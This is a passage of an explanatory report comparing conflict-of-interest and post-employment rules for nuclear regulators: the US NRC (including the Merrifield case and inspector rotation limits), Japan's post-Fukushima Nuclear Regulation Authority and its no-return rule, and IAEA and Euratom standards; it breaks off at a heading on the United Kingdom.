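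If she had been a branch chief, she could meet the NRC on her first day at the vendor to argue for a generous reading of rule C. A former office director would have to wait a year, though she could write the argument for a colleague to present. The two-year ban would also cover every case pending in her office during her last year, which could be many if the office licensed reactors. For one year she also could not help a foreign government influence American officials.

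In either job, she could work on application A behind the scenes from her first day at the vendor.

### How the NRC enforces the bans

Management Directive 7.12, *Enforcement of Post-Employment Restrictions* (2023), sets out the NRC's procedure for handling possible violations. Employees who learn of one should report it to the agency's inspector general, who decides whether to investigate. If the inspector general finds a violation, the evidence goes to the Office of Government Ethics and the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, seek civil penalties, or ask a court to order the person to stop.

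The NRC can act itself once the Justice Department has decided not to bring a case. In 2023 the agency replaced the formal administrative hearings that its directive provided for at this stage with informal steps. A manager can take these steps after consulting the NRC's lawyers if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the rules. The manager can write to the former employee to explain the NRC's position, or tell staff not to deal with her on the case. If the NRC has already relied on a forbidden communication in a decision, the manager can consider how to correct that.

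Telling NRC staff not to take a former employee's calls could work well, since contact is what the law forbids. But someone must first report a call, and the only other witness is often the person who answered it, who may be an old friend. Employees do not break the law by receiving a forbidden call, although they should consult an ethics official if they expect one. Nothing in the directive suggests that the NRC routinely checks what its former staff are doing.

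A former official who breaks the law can face up to five years in prison, as well as criminal or civil fines, according to the Department of Commerce. An employer who induces her to break it can face the same punishment. But the only penalty the NRC cites as an example of enforcement is a $5,000 settlement with a former senior official of another agency. Within a year of resigning, she had joined a company's board and had arranged and attended a meeting between the company and her old agency about a pending matter. A $5,000 penalty would do little to deter a well-paid director, although an investigation might.

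Former employees who are unsure can ask the NRC's lawyers for advice, even years after leaving. But only a formal opinion from the Office of Government Ethics guarantees that someone who follows it in good faith will not be prosecuted.

### Whether an ethics pledge adds to the bans

Presidents can require more of their own appointees than the statute does. President Biden's *Executive Order 13989* (2021) required every new appointee in an executive agency to sign a contractual commitment on ethics. At the NRC, such a pledge would apply to commissioners and other political appointees, not to career inspectors and engineers.

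President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) reported that it had lengthened the cooling-off period for appointees who left to join lobbying firms and imposed a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which former officials advise lobbyists without contacting the government themselves. The ban partly closed the statute's gap on behind-the-scenes work for appointees.

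Trump issued no replacement that day, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* (2025). There still seems to have been none in March 2026, when the Department of Commerce summarized the restrictions on its senior political and career employees without mentioning a pledge. On that evidence, a commissioner appointed since Trump's return faces only the ordinary statutory bans after leaving office. It is less certain whether the revocation released appointees who had already signed Biden's pledge, because his order made it a contractual commitment. The NRC's directive allows for a successor to the 2021 order, so the agency could enforce a new pledge with comparable terms without changing its procedures.

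## What must NRC officials do while seeking a job, or on arriving from industry?

The bans on former NRC employees begin when they leave, but an official can do a company far bigger favours while still in office, such as voting for its application or deciding that a fault at its plant doesn't deserve a formal finding. The rules for serving officials therefore rely on recusal.

### Looking for a job while in office

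The main rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, a federal criminal law on conflicts of interest. According to the NRC's summary for staff, employees may not take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that could directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an organisation they serve, or an organisation with which they are negotiating or have arranged a future job.

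Section 208 covers general rules as well as cases about identified parties, so it applies to more matters than the lifetime ban on former employees. For example, an NRC engineer who is negotiating for a job with a reactor developer may not help write a rule that would directly affect the developer's finances.

The NRC gives the example of an employee who is working on a licence amendment and wants a job with the licensee. She has to get the work transferred to a colleague before she approaches the licensee.

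The statute covers only negotiations and arrangements, but the government-wide standards of conduct require recusal earlier. Under those standards, an employee is seeking employment as soon as she sends a company an unsolicited message about a possible job, or gives any answer except a refusal when the company approaches her. This includes suggesting that they talk again after the review is over, but not simply asking for an application form. She can return to the company's cases once either side has ended the discussions, or if two months pass with no sign that the company is interested in her résumé.

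These rules do not apply to an inspector who hopes to work for a plant's owner next year but has not yet contacted anyone, so she does not have to recuse herself. Critics of the revolving door worry about her at least as much as about an official who is openly negotiating for a job.

An employee who steps aside should tell whoever assigns her work. Since 2012, officials senior enough to file public financial disclosure reports have also had to notify an ethics official in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. Employees who work on larger NRC purchases must promptly report in writing any job contact with a bidder, then either turn the job down or stop working on the purchase. An employee also needs written permission before doing paid work in her spare time for a licensee, an NRC contractor, a nuclear trade association or a law firm that regularly appears before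 the agency.

### Arriving from the industry

Section 208 no longer applies to a former employer once an official has cut every financial tie with it, but a weaker rule on impartiality then applies. For one year after leaving a company, an official must stay out of cases in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless the agency authorises her to take part. The NRC gives the example of an inspector who worked for the licensee within the year before an inspection.

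This rule does not cover general regulations. In her first week, a new commissioner from a utility could vote on a regulation the utility had lobbied for, as long as she had no remaining financial interest in the company.

The one-year period is also short. The chairman, Ho Nieh, came straight from Southern Nuclear at the start of December 2025, so the rule would have kept him out of the company's cases only until early December 2026. Douglas Weaver had left Westinghouse about three years before he returned to the NRC, so the rule would not have covered Westinghouse, though it would have covered clients he had advised as a consultant in the year before his return. The ethics pledge that President Trump revoked had set a two-year period for new appointees. Both periods are minimums, and nominees to the commission can agree to stay away from a company for longer in the ethics agreements they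 sign before the Senate votes on their nominations.

Recusal is more disruptive at the top of the agency. If an inspector has to recuse herself, her manager can send someone else, but nobody can replace a recused commissioner, so the other four have to decide without her.

A company might use severance pay to reward an executive for taking a post at its regulator. If it makes her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning of her move, she must stay out of its cases for two years instead of one. Payments under the company's established benefits programme do not count. Once she is in office, another criminal law forbids a company to top up her government salary.

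An NRC official who comes from industry may keep a pension from her old employer. But if the company has to fund the pension, she has a financial interest in its ability to pay, and section 208 bars her from working on any matter that could threaten it. Few single decisions would threaten a large utility's pension payments, so this would rarely keep her out of a case.

| Tie to a company | Work the official must avoid | How long |
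|---|---|---|
| Seeking a job there | Cases and general rules that would affect its finances | Until the discussions end, or until she leaves for the job |
| Worked there recently | Cases in which it is a party | One year after leaving the company |
| Special leaving payment over $10,000 | Cases in which it is a party | Two years after the payment |
| Owns shares or bonds on the NRC's prohibited list | Cases and general rules that would affect the investment | Until she sells, normally within 90 days |

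### The ban on nuclear investments

Most federal employees may own a small amount of stock in a company whose cases they handle, up to $15,000 according to the NRC's summary, which is some years old. The *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994) bar many NRC employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning any security issued by a company on a list that the agency publishes at least once a year.

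The securities ban covers commissioners, the inspector general, senior managers and lower-ranking staff with certain regulatory duties. The list of prohibited investments includes companies that own, build or design power reactors, engineering firms that serve them, major nuclear fuel companies, and the parent companies of all of these. It also includes energy and utility funds with more than a quarter of their assets in such companies. Bonds, share options and interests held through a trust all count as securities, so a utility executive who joined the commission could not simply keep her options in the parent company.

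A new official has to certify what her family owns and sell any prohibited investments within 90 days. Until she sells an investment, she must stay out of matters that would affect it. The chairman can allow more time for undue hardship, or waive the ban if, for instance, a legal obstacle prevents the sale. An official who keeps a security under such a waiver must still recuse herself from matters that would affect it, unless she gets a separate waiver to take part.

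In its report for the six months to March 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) described 11 employees who had reported themselves for owning prohibited securities. In the investigations it had completed, it found that employees had broken the rule, but found no evidence that they had worked substantially on cases about those companies or gained much from the investments. Ethics officials made them sell the securities. Because these employees reported themselves, the cases do not show how many others owned such securities and did not report it.

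### The Merrifield case

The rules on job-seeking were seriously tested in 2007, when Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield left for Shaw Group, which maintained and built nuclear plants. The NRC at first refused to give the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, any of the inspector general's file on the case, but POGO later obtained hundreds of pages. What follows relies mainly on POGO's account, which is not neutral because POGO had itself complained to the inspector general about Merrifield.

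Merrifield began his job search in 2006, when he hired a Philadelphia lawyer to look for jobs. He told Bloomberg that there was a "Chinese wall" between him and the lawyer, according to a letter that POGO sent to the NRC's chairman. Under the standards of conduct, a company that an agent approaches becomes a prospective employer only when the agent names it to the official. As long as the lawyer kept the companies' names from him, Merrifield could still vote on matters that affected them.

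Months before his term ended, Merrifield stopped using the firewall and began calling and visiting possible employers himself, according to POGO's *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws*. At an NRC conference in 2007, he asked a licensee's chief executive why the executive had not contacted him with a job offer. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, thought this "possibly inappropriate". Once Merrifield began approaching companies himself, he had to keep track of each one and recuse himself from matters involving it.

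Merrifield still had no offers, so he asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest nuclear utility, to recommend him to Shaw and General Electric. The chief executive did so, and Merrifield later asked him what pay to request. The recusal rules were a poor fit for this situation because Exelon was not going to employ Merrifield, though it had done him a valuable favour while he could still vote on its reactors. The rule against using an NRC position for personal gain fits best.

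Merrifield told his staff orally when he was recusing himself, but did not give them a list of the companies involved. One staff member told investigators that Merrifield didn't want the details of his job search to become public, and that a possible freedom of information request was a major reason he didn't put the recusals in writing. The weakness here was in the rules, which generally let officials recuse themselves orally. The 2012 requirement to notify ethics officials would now create a record, although not necessarily a public one.

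The most serious findings concern two votes in the two months before he accepted the job at Shaw. He voted to approve China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, in which Shaw had a financial interest. He also voted to change the criteria for emergency cooling systems, which POGO said would directly benefit Westinghouse. Shaw owned 20% of that company. According to POGO, he did this against the advice of the NRC's general counsel, while he was directly involved in job negotiations with Shaw, Westinghouse and General Electric. The inspector general wrote that the two matters "could have potentially" benefited all three companies financially.

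Section 208 should have kept him out of both votes. The general counsel's warning evidently could not make him step aside. The agency may have been confused about the law, because POGO later urged it to reconsider its position that vendors and licensees' contractors fell outside conflict-of-interest restrictions. Section 208 applies to any prospective employer, with or without an NRC licence.

The inspector general also found that Merrifield took part in 27 final decisions that could have benefited licensees or their contractors. The investigation concluded that he "did not take effective measures to prevent a potential conflict of interest" in his last two months on the commission. The 27 decisions are weaker evidence than the two votes, because almost anything the commission decides could benefit some licensee or contractor, and POGO's account does not show that each decision affected a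 company he was negotiating with. Still, the number suggests that it is difficult for a commissioner to keep voting while looking for work across the industry.

POGO had earlier criticised two policies that the commission approved in his last months. On 17 April, the commission approved a rule he had championed to ease restrictions on early construction work at nuclear sites. On 25 June, it approved recommendations for faster licensing from a task force he chaired. Both policies could have helped Shaw, but they also helped everyone else who wanted to build reactors, and he may have supported them anyway.

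Merrifield signed a contract with Shaw while he was still a commissioner. His term ended on 30 June 2007, and on 11 July Shaw announced that he would be a vice president of its Power Group. Federal law did not require him to wait before taking the job.

The disclosure rules failed in Merrifield's case. He did not mention on his departing financial report that he had accepted Shaw's offer, or that potential employers had given him $3,552.47 in travel. According to POGO's letter to a later chairman, Gregory Jaczko, Merrifield disclosed both only after the inspector general subpoenaed his records. Officials fill in these forms themselves, and a missing entry may go unnoticed unless somebody already has a reason to look for it.

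The inspector general referred the case to the Department of Justice, but the US Attorney's office in Maryland declined to prosecute. POGO's account gives no reason. In October 2009, POGO (2009) wrote to President Obama and called on the White House to seek civil penalties, which require less proof than a criminal conviction. It also asked Jaczko to bar Merrifield from contacting the NRC for as long as the law allowed, and to make commissioners put their recusals in writing.

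POGO said in its headline that Merrifield had violated ethics laws, but the words it quoted from the inspector general were more cautious. No criminal court tested the findings because prosecutors refused to bring a case. POGO's account includes no reply from Merrifield.

### How the NRC judges an inspector's objectivity

Resident inspectors work for years among the people they check, so they may lose their detachment even if they never look for another job. Chapter 0102 of the NRC's inspection manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards licensees, vendors and their employees. An inspector fails this standard if her feelings about the plant manager lead her to overlook real faults or pursue trivial ones. Managers are to judge objectivity from patterns of behaviour.

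The NRC's March 2025 version of the chapter, which was still current in August 2026, requires managers to watch each inspector at work on site at least once a year, if practicable, and to record her objectivity in her annual performance review. They should consider, for example, whether she checks the licensee's information independently and whether the facts support her findings. Resident inspectors must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site or getting to know their backup site, where they may notice practices that are better or worse than those they are used to.

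The NRC measure "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which seems to cover these visits, got the lowest rating, red, for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributed the rating to the government shutdown late that year and expected it to return to green in 2026. The shutdown could well have prevented visits planned for the last quarter, so one bad year is not much evidence of a decline.

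Managers also ask the licensee's staff about its dealings with inspectors. This could make the checks better at catching hostile inspectors than lenient ones, because a company has little reason to complain about leniency. Managers have to verify complaints before acting on them, which gives strict inspectors some protection. To catch a lenient inspector, they depend mostly on their own observations and on colleagues who inspect the same plant.

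Managers may also be too lenient. In its report for the six months to September 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) described a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings of apparent violations. The office did not substantiate the complaint, and found instances in which the supervisor had come to agree with an inspector.

### How long an inspector may stay at one plant

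The NRC has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978, and in 1980 Congress was already worried that frequent contact with licensees' staff might make the inspectors less objective. The agency planned to move each inspector at least every five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a report by the congressional audit office, found that the agency had not yet made anyone move, because it feared that many would resign. Government allowances did not cover the full cost of moving, so each inspector was likely to lose $7,700 on average.

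In 1998 the commission chose a limit of seven years over five, citing "the realities of the budget situation". *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commission raised the limit to ten years on 16 September 2025 because the NRC was having trouble filling resident inspector posts. Inspectors have to live near their plants, and *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) points out that the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years.

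The stated reason for both decisions was money or staffing, not evidence that inspectors stay objective longer than the agency had assumed. NRC staff did consider objectivity in 2025 and concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of it. The commission asked them to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but not how it had affected objectivity.

The ten-year limit on an inspector's total time at a site is in chapter 2515, the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in a version that took effect in July 2026. It is no longer in chapter 0102, and it is not in chapter 1202, the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025), which is a checklist for handing a site over to a new inspector. A promotion to senior resident inspector does not restart the count. The director of the NRC's reactor office can approve longer stays. There is no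 limit on the total time someone may work as a resident inspector across different sites.

The NRC moved the limit after a complaint about an inspector who had completed a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its licensee, and then accepted a tour at a neighbouring plant run by the same licensee. The inspector general found that this broke no policy, but the NRC's guidance was inconsistent. Chapter 0102 still had the seven-year limit, while a 2024 revision of chapter 2515 let managers send inspectors back to the same plant, even without another assignment in between. In response, the NRC took the limit out of chapter 0102. Its *Change Notice 25-004* (2025) described the revision of that chapter only as a new format with "clarifications on requirements".

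Under the 2026 version of chapter 2515, inspectors should not normally return to a plant where they were stationed before. A regional administrator can send one back after at least four years in other posts, but must document the reasons. The administrator should consider whether other qualified people are available, whether the plant's senior managers have changed, and whether the inspector can still be objective. With that approval, an inspector could spend 20 of 24 years at the same plant.

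### Financial disclosure and outside checks

Ethics officials depend heavily on what employees tell them. The *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2022) by the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics programmes across the executive branch, records that the NRC had to collect 195 public disclosure reports and 1,318 confidential ones for 2021. That is more than one report for every two of its 2,788 full-time employees. Most filers report when they start and then once a year, so the reports are better at revealing shareholdings than job talks that last a few weeks.

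The wider federal ethics system may have weakened since then. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) examined federal ethics programmes and found lower compliance with the rules in 2025, as well as a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations. The Center is a campaign group. Its findings cover the whole executive branch, so the NRC's own record may be better or worse.

The NRC's inspector general can investigate promises of future jobs in return for favourable treatment. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes seven NRC investigations, none of which concerned such a promise. Such deals may be rare, but they would also be hard to detect, because the official and the company would both want to keep them secret.

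## How did Japan's rules change after Fukushima?

After the Fukushima accident, Japan decided to block some job moves altogether, whereas American rules mostly let people move and then limit what they may do in their new jobs. The accident happened in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and reactor cores melted. At the time, the main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The United States had given up a similar arrangement in the 1970s.

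### Amakudari at the power companies

Under *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), retired METI officials often took well-paid posts at power companies. An American official usually looks for such a job himself, as Jeffrey Merrifield did. In Japan the ministry also had an interest in the job, because a company that had hired one retired official might later hire another. In theory, an official who was hard on a utility could hurt his colleagues' job prospects as well as his own.

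After the accident, METI found that 68 of its former career officials had taken top posts at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, and that 13 were in senior posts there in 2011, The Japan Times reported. TEPCO had taken five, close to the average of between five and six per supplier.

The count probably understates the practice, because METI was investigating itself and counted only elite officials in senior posts at the suppliers. It left out lower-ranking staff and anyone who went to a contractor. The count also doesn't show how many of the 68 had dealt with nuclear safety. METI oversaw the whole electricity business, so some may have spent their careers on prices or fuel supply.

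The best-known case involves Toru Ishida, who ran METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. He left the ministry in the summer of 2010 and became a senior adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, two months before the accident. His move became public on 8 April, while the emergency at the plant continued. Later that month the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, told former top METI officials, including those from NISA, not to take jobs at power companies after retirement. The Japan Times described this both as a request and as a requirement, and mentioned no penalty. Edano's statement did not cover officials who had already retired, including Ishida, but he said the government expected Ishida to take "an appropriate measure".

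American law would also have allowed Ishida to join TEPCO, but it would have barred him, as a former senior official, from contacting his old agency on the company's behalf for one year.

### What the parliamentary inquiry concluded

The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own commission to investigate the accident. According to *主張/異動ルールの緩和/原子力規制の独立をくずすな* (2026), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Akahata, the commission concluded that the regulators and the companies had in effect changed places, and that the regulators had become the companies' captives. The commission called for a new regulator independent of the ministries promoting nuclear power, of the operators and of politicians. Katsuta and Suzuki's *Japan’s Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* gives a similar account of the finding, and adds that both old safety bodies had long been close to pro-nuclear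 organisations.

This finding concerns the whole relationship between the regulators and the companies. It doesn't prove that jobs for retired officials caused any particular lax decision. NISA had other reasons to be lenient, since the ministry above it wanted reactors to run and NISA's staff depended on that ministry for their next posting. One way to separate these influences is to compare companies that took many former officials with those that took few, as some statistical studies of amakudari have tried to do.

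If several ties could each have weakened the regulator, it was reasonable for the Diet to cut all of them without first working out which had done the most harm.

### Who may become a commissioner

In June 2012 the Diet passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA opened that September under the Environment Ministry and replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. A chairman and four commissioners lead it. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet.

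The law bars anyone who runs or works for a nuclear business from serving as a commissioner, according to the English text published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012). The ban covers fuel and waste companies as well as reactor operators, and it also applies to people who work for those companies' associations. If a commissioner takes such a job while in office, the prime minister must dismiss them.

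The law doesn't mention people who used to work for an operator, so on its own it would let a utility executive become a commissioner immediately after resigning. The government dealt with this on 3 July 2012 by adopting selection rules, which Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided* describes. They exclude anyone who, in the previous three years, worked for a nuclear operator or its group, or personally received more than 500,000 yen (about $6,000 at the time) from a single operator in any one year. Because the three-year period is not in the law, a later government could presumably shorten it without the Diet amending the law, although both houses would still have to approve each candidate.

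Katsuta and Suzuki describe the three-year exclusion as a rule for NRA staff. That seems to be a mistake, because the government wrote the selection rules for the chairman and commissioners, and the NRA has since taken on staff who are still employed by companies.

Japan's three-year rule would have excluded Ho Nieh, who went straight from Southern Nuclear to the US commission. The current Japanese commissioners have very different backgrounds from the American ones. The table draws on the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Profile of Commissioners* as of September 2025.

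| Commissioner | Joined the NRA | Main career before that | Earlier private-sector job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinsuke Yamanaka (chairman) | 2017 | Professor of nuclear engineering, Osaka University | None listed |
| Tomoyuki Sugiyama | 2022 | Reactor safety researcher, Japan Atomic Energy Agency | None listed |
| Shinya Nagasaki | 2024 | Professor specialising in radioactive waste, Tokyo and McMaster universities | Shikoku Electric Power, 1989 to 1991 |
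| Koshun Yamaoka | 2024 | Professor of seismology, Nagoya University | None listed |
| Reiko Kanda | 2025 | Radiation protection researcher at national institutes | Sumitomo Metal Industries, 1990 to 1992 |

Only Nagasaki has worked for a power company, and he left it 33 years before his appointment. Nobody on the list has worked as a reactor operator, whereas the American commission includes a former one. It is hard to tell from a list of careers how much a regulator loses by lacking that experience, particularly as Japanese commissioners can get advice from staff who know the plants better.

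Academics can have ties to the industry without ever working in it. An operator might fund a professor's laboratory and might hire the professor's students. The limit of 500,000 yen applied only to money that candidates received personally. The Diet tried to make the other ties public through *原子力規制委員会設置等に関する件*, a resolution that accompanied the law. It asked the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to adopt internal rules requiring it to publish operators' donations to a commissioner's research or laboratory, both during the commissioner's time in office and in the three years before. Commissioners were to accept no such donations while in office. The NRA was also to publish how many of each commissioner's students had gone to work for each operator.

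The selection rules evidently don't treat the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a public research body, as an operator, even though it has reactors that the NRA regulates. Sugiyama came directly from a senior post at the agency. Toyoshi Fuketa, who joined the commission in 2012 and chaired it from 2017 to 2022, had spent 25 years at the agency and its predecessor.

Commissioners face fewer restrictions when they leave. They must keep official secrets for life, and can go to prison for up to a year if they don't, but none of the law's main articles bars them from joining an operator. Fuketa now heads decommissioning at the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, according to the NRC's *Toyoshi Fuketa*. The corporation is a public body, not a power company, so his move is not the kind of amakudari METI counted.

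### The no-return rule

NISA had 354 staff on loan from METI, far more than the number of METI officials who worked at the power companies. The ministry could move them back in its ordinary job rotation, so an inspector who annoyed the nuclear industry might soon be working for the people whose job was to promote it. This tie probably affected more daily decisions than the hope of a utility job, which was realistic only for a few senior people.

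The "no-return" rule was meant to stop officials who joined the new regulator from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* (Asahi Shimbun, February 2012) that the government's first version would apply to only seven senior officials in an agency of 485. More than 70% of the staff, 354 people, would come from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Nearly all of them would be free to go back after a few years, and other METI officials would then replace them.

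The government apparently settled for this because it feared that officials would refuse to join the agency if they couldn't return to their original ministries. Nuclear power had become a less attractive field because the government planned to rely on it less. Some members of the ruling Democratic Party suggested that the agency hire its own people, but the agency expected to recruit only 12 in its first year, so a strict rule risked leaving it short of staff.

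An earlier no-return rule had lasted only about a decade. When Japan separated its Financial Services Agency from the Finance Ministry in 1998, it barred the agency's most senior officials from returning to the ministry. In 2009, according to Sekine, the government let a senior official go back.

The figure of seven comes from a plan that never became law. When the Diet debated the bill later in 2012, the Liberal Democratic Party, Komeito and the Communists, all then in opposition, insisted that the rule cover everyone, and the government gave way, according to Akahata. The Diet's resolution confirms that the law applies the rule to all staff of the NRA's secretariat, which employs its inspectors and reviewers. The resolution also asked the government to follow the spirit of the rule as far as possible during the first five years, which shows that the law allowed some leeway in that period.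 An official who moved from METI in 2012 might therefore have been able to return until about September 2017.

The rule is in the law's supplementary provisions, so the government can't relax it without the Diet's approval. It applies only to moves into government bodies that promote nuclear power. NRA staff may still go to other ministries, and METI officials may still come to the NRA. Akahata also reports that a separate ban prevents NRA staff from taking jobs in the nuclear industry after they leave, but doesn't specify how long it lasts or which companies it covers.

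### How the NRA has applied it

Masaya Yasui, a former METI official, took the top job in the secretariat in January 2017 and was photographed at his first press conference (AFLO, *Director General of Nuclear Regulation Authority*, 2017). His appointment broke no rule, since officials may move from METI to the secretariat. But it shows that the no-return rule can do little about the attitudes and friendships that people bring with them. The rule works by removing the prospect of a later post at METI, which a secretary-general near the end of his career may not have expected anyway.

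By July 2022, Katayama was secretary-general, Kaneko was deputy and Ichimura was technical head, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和４年度第１回政策評価懇談会 議事録* (2022), the minutes of a policy review meeting. The minutes do not describe their earlier careers.

Managers still move between the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and the rest of the government. The NRA's secretariat had 62 managers in October 2022, according to its official table of appointments, *管理職への任用状況等について（令和４年度）* (2023). Eight managers were there on loan from other ministries, and two of the secretariat's own were serving elsewhere. The table does not name the ministries, so it does not show whether any of the eight came from METI.

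Officials can also work closely with METI without changing jobs. Akahata reports that staff of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) held informal talks with METI's energy agency before the government changed the law to effectively let reactors run for more than 60 years. In its review of the 2022 fiscal year, the NRA reported that it had decided to publish, in principle, records of its meetings with government bodies that promote nuclear power.

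### The proposal to relax the rule

In 2012 the Liberal Democratic Party insisted that the no-return rule should cover everyone, but on 8 June 2026, now in government, it urged Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to relax the rule. It argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had recommended making it easier for staff to move. The IAEA had sent a review team to Japan in January and February and delivered its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

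The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told a parliamentary committee on 17 June that changing the rule would raise concerns about the NRA's independence, and that the matter needed careful study even though the IAEA had recommended the change. Akahata, which opposes any change, cited press reports that the government had begun to consider amending the law. The rule was still in force in early July.

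### Staff on loan from companies

The law stops NRA staff from returning to METI, but the NRA has taken in more people who expect to return to private companies. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, drew attention to this in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (January 2026). It cites Cabinet Secretariat figures showing that the number of private-sector staff posted to the NRA has risen significantly since 2012. CNIC accepts that these people are not a particularly high share of the NRA's 1,064 employees.

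It objects more to where they work. Some come from companies that the NRA regulates, or from those companies' subcontractors, and the NRA has placed them in its licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research. A researcher on loan might help test a computer model, but someone in a licensing department works where the NRA decides whether a reactor may run.

Government rules forbid secondees to handle business connected with their home company, or to hold a post in which they could grant it a licence or approval. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not all of them. For example, an engineer from one utility might help review another utility's earthquake calculations. If the NRA accepts a cheaper method, her own employer could benefit by using it later, even though she handled none of its business. A subcontractor's employee may face a similar conflict if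 the subcontractor also works for the applicant.

A METI official who moves to the NRA can't return to METI, but an engineer on loan from a company can return to her employer. One possible defence of this difference is that METI promotes the whole industry, so an official who hoped to return there would have a conflict in almost every case. An engineer on loan from a single company has a conflict in fewer cases, and her manager can give her other work. This defence is weaker when companies share an interest in the outcome, as they often do when the NRA interprets a safety standard for the first time.

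CNIC's statement identifies no decision that a secondee improperly influenced, and it includes no reply from the NRA. The NRA's review of 2022 treats outside recruitment as part of securing and training staff. The agency hired 23 people with work experience that year, and 34 of the 74 recruits it had lined up for the next year also had experience. The Diet had also asked for exchanges, on the grounds that regulators need technical ability to be independent, but its resolution named international organisations, universities and research institutes, not companies.

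Under standards that took effect in July 2013, operators had to prepare for severe accidents such as core damage, and every reactor needed a new review before it could restart. Katsuta and Suzuki report that by the end of January 2017 the NRA had approved 10 units and was reviewing 16 more. Sugiyama, now a commissioner, joined the NRA on loan from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency in 2014, worked on the severe-accident part of these reviews, and was back at the research agency by 2016. His secondment gave the NRA specialist knowledge without its having to borrow anyone from a power company.

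## What do other countries and international standards require?

International rules call for nuclear regulators to be independent of the industry and its promoters, but leave each country to decide what its officials may do when they leave. No treaty required Japan to bar its nuclear officials from particular jobs. France can imprison some former officials for taking a prohibited job, while Britain asks its civil servants to apply for permission before they take a new one.

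### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The main treaty is the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, to which the United States, Japan and the four countries described below belong. Article 8 requires each country to give its regulator enough authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

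The article requires a separation of functions, but it does not stop staff from moving between the regulator and the industry, and it sets no cooling-off period. Japan's arrangement before Fukushima was hard to reconcile with the required separation. But a country whose inspectors all came from one power company and all hoped to return to it could still comply on paper.

### The IAEA's standards

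The IAEA's safety standards are more detailed. They include requirements, which use the word "shall", and guides, which use "should". Neither normally binds a country by itself, but review teams like the one that visited Japan in early 2026 assess regulators against both.

GSR Part 1, the IAEA's requirement on the legal framework for safety, states that a regulator "shall be free from any pressures" from government departments, other organisations or "authorized parties", the IAEA's term for licensees and anyone else with a regulator's permission to operate. The accompanying guide on staffing, GSG-12, covers people who change jobs. It advises regulators to take special care when they recruit from authorized parties, to keep such recruits out of roles that create conflicts of interest, and to have a process for identifying and dealing with conflicts. It doesn't suggest how long a recruit should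 stay away from a former employer's business, so a regulator could follow the guide with a one-year rule like the NRC's, a longer one, or none at all.

The IAEA expects regulators to hire from the industry. It recommends that inspectors of major facilities have work experience, preferably at facilities like those they will inspect. It also asks managers to review staff assignments regularly to keep dealings with licensees objective, which is a looser version of the NRC's limit on an inspector's time at one plant. The secondments it suggests for training are to other regulators, not to companies.

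The guide contains almost nothing about staff leaving the regulator for industry, and the one passage that touches on the subject could encourage such moves. The IAEA advises regulators to attend to salaries, status, offices and "post retirement opportunities" so that they can compete with other employers. The guide doesn't specify these opportunities, which may mean work for the regulator itself, since an appendix recommends recent retirees as a source of outside advice. But a regulator could just as well read the phrase as a reason to let its staff move into industry, and Japan's economy ministry could have used it to defend amakudari.

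### The Euratom directive

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), which strengthened EU nuclear safety law after Fukushima, requires each member state to ensure that its regulator "establishes procedures for the prevention and resolution of any conflicts of interest". The regulator must also be functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and may not take instructions from them on its regulatory work. Member states had until August 2017 to put these duties into national law. The duties apply even to countries without nuclear installations, which are exempt from some of the directive's other requirements.

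The preamble explains that expertise is scarce in such a specialised industry, so senior people may rotate between companies and regulators, and conflicts of interest therefore need special attention. The Council accepted this movement and asked members to manage it. It set no cooling-off period, so a regulator with a thorough recusal system and no limits on later jobs could argue that it complied.

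Of the four countries below, only France is still bound by the directive, since Britain has left the EU and Euratom.

### The United Kingdom

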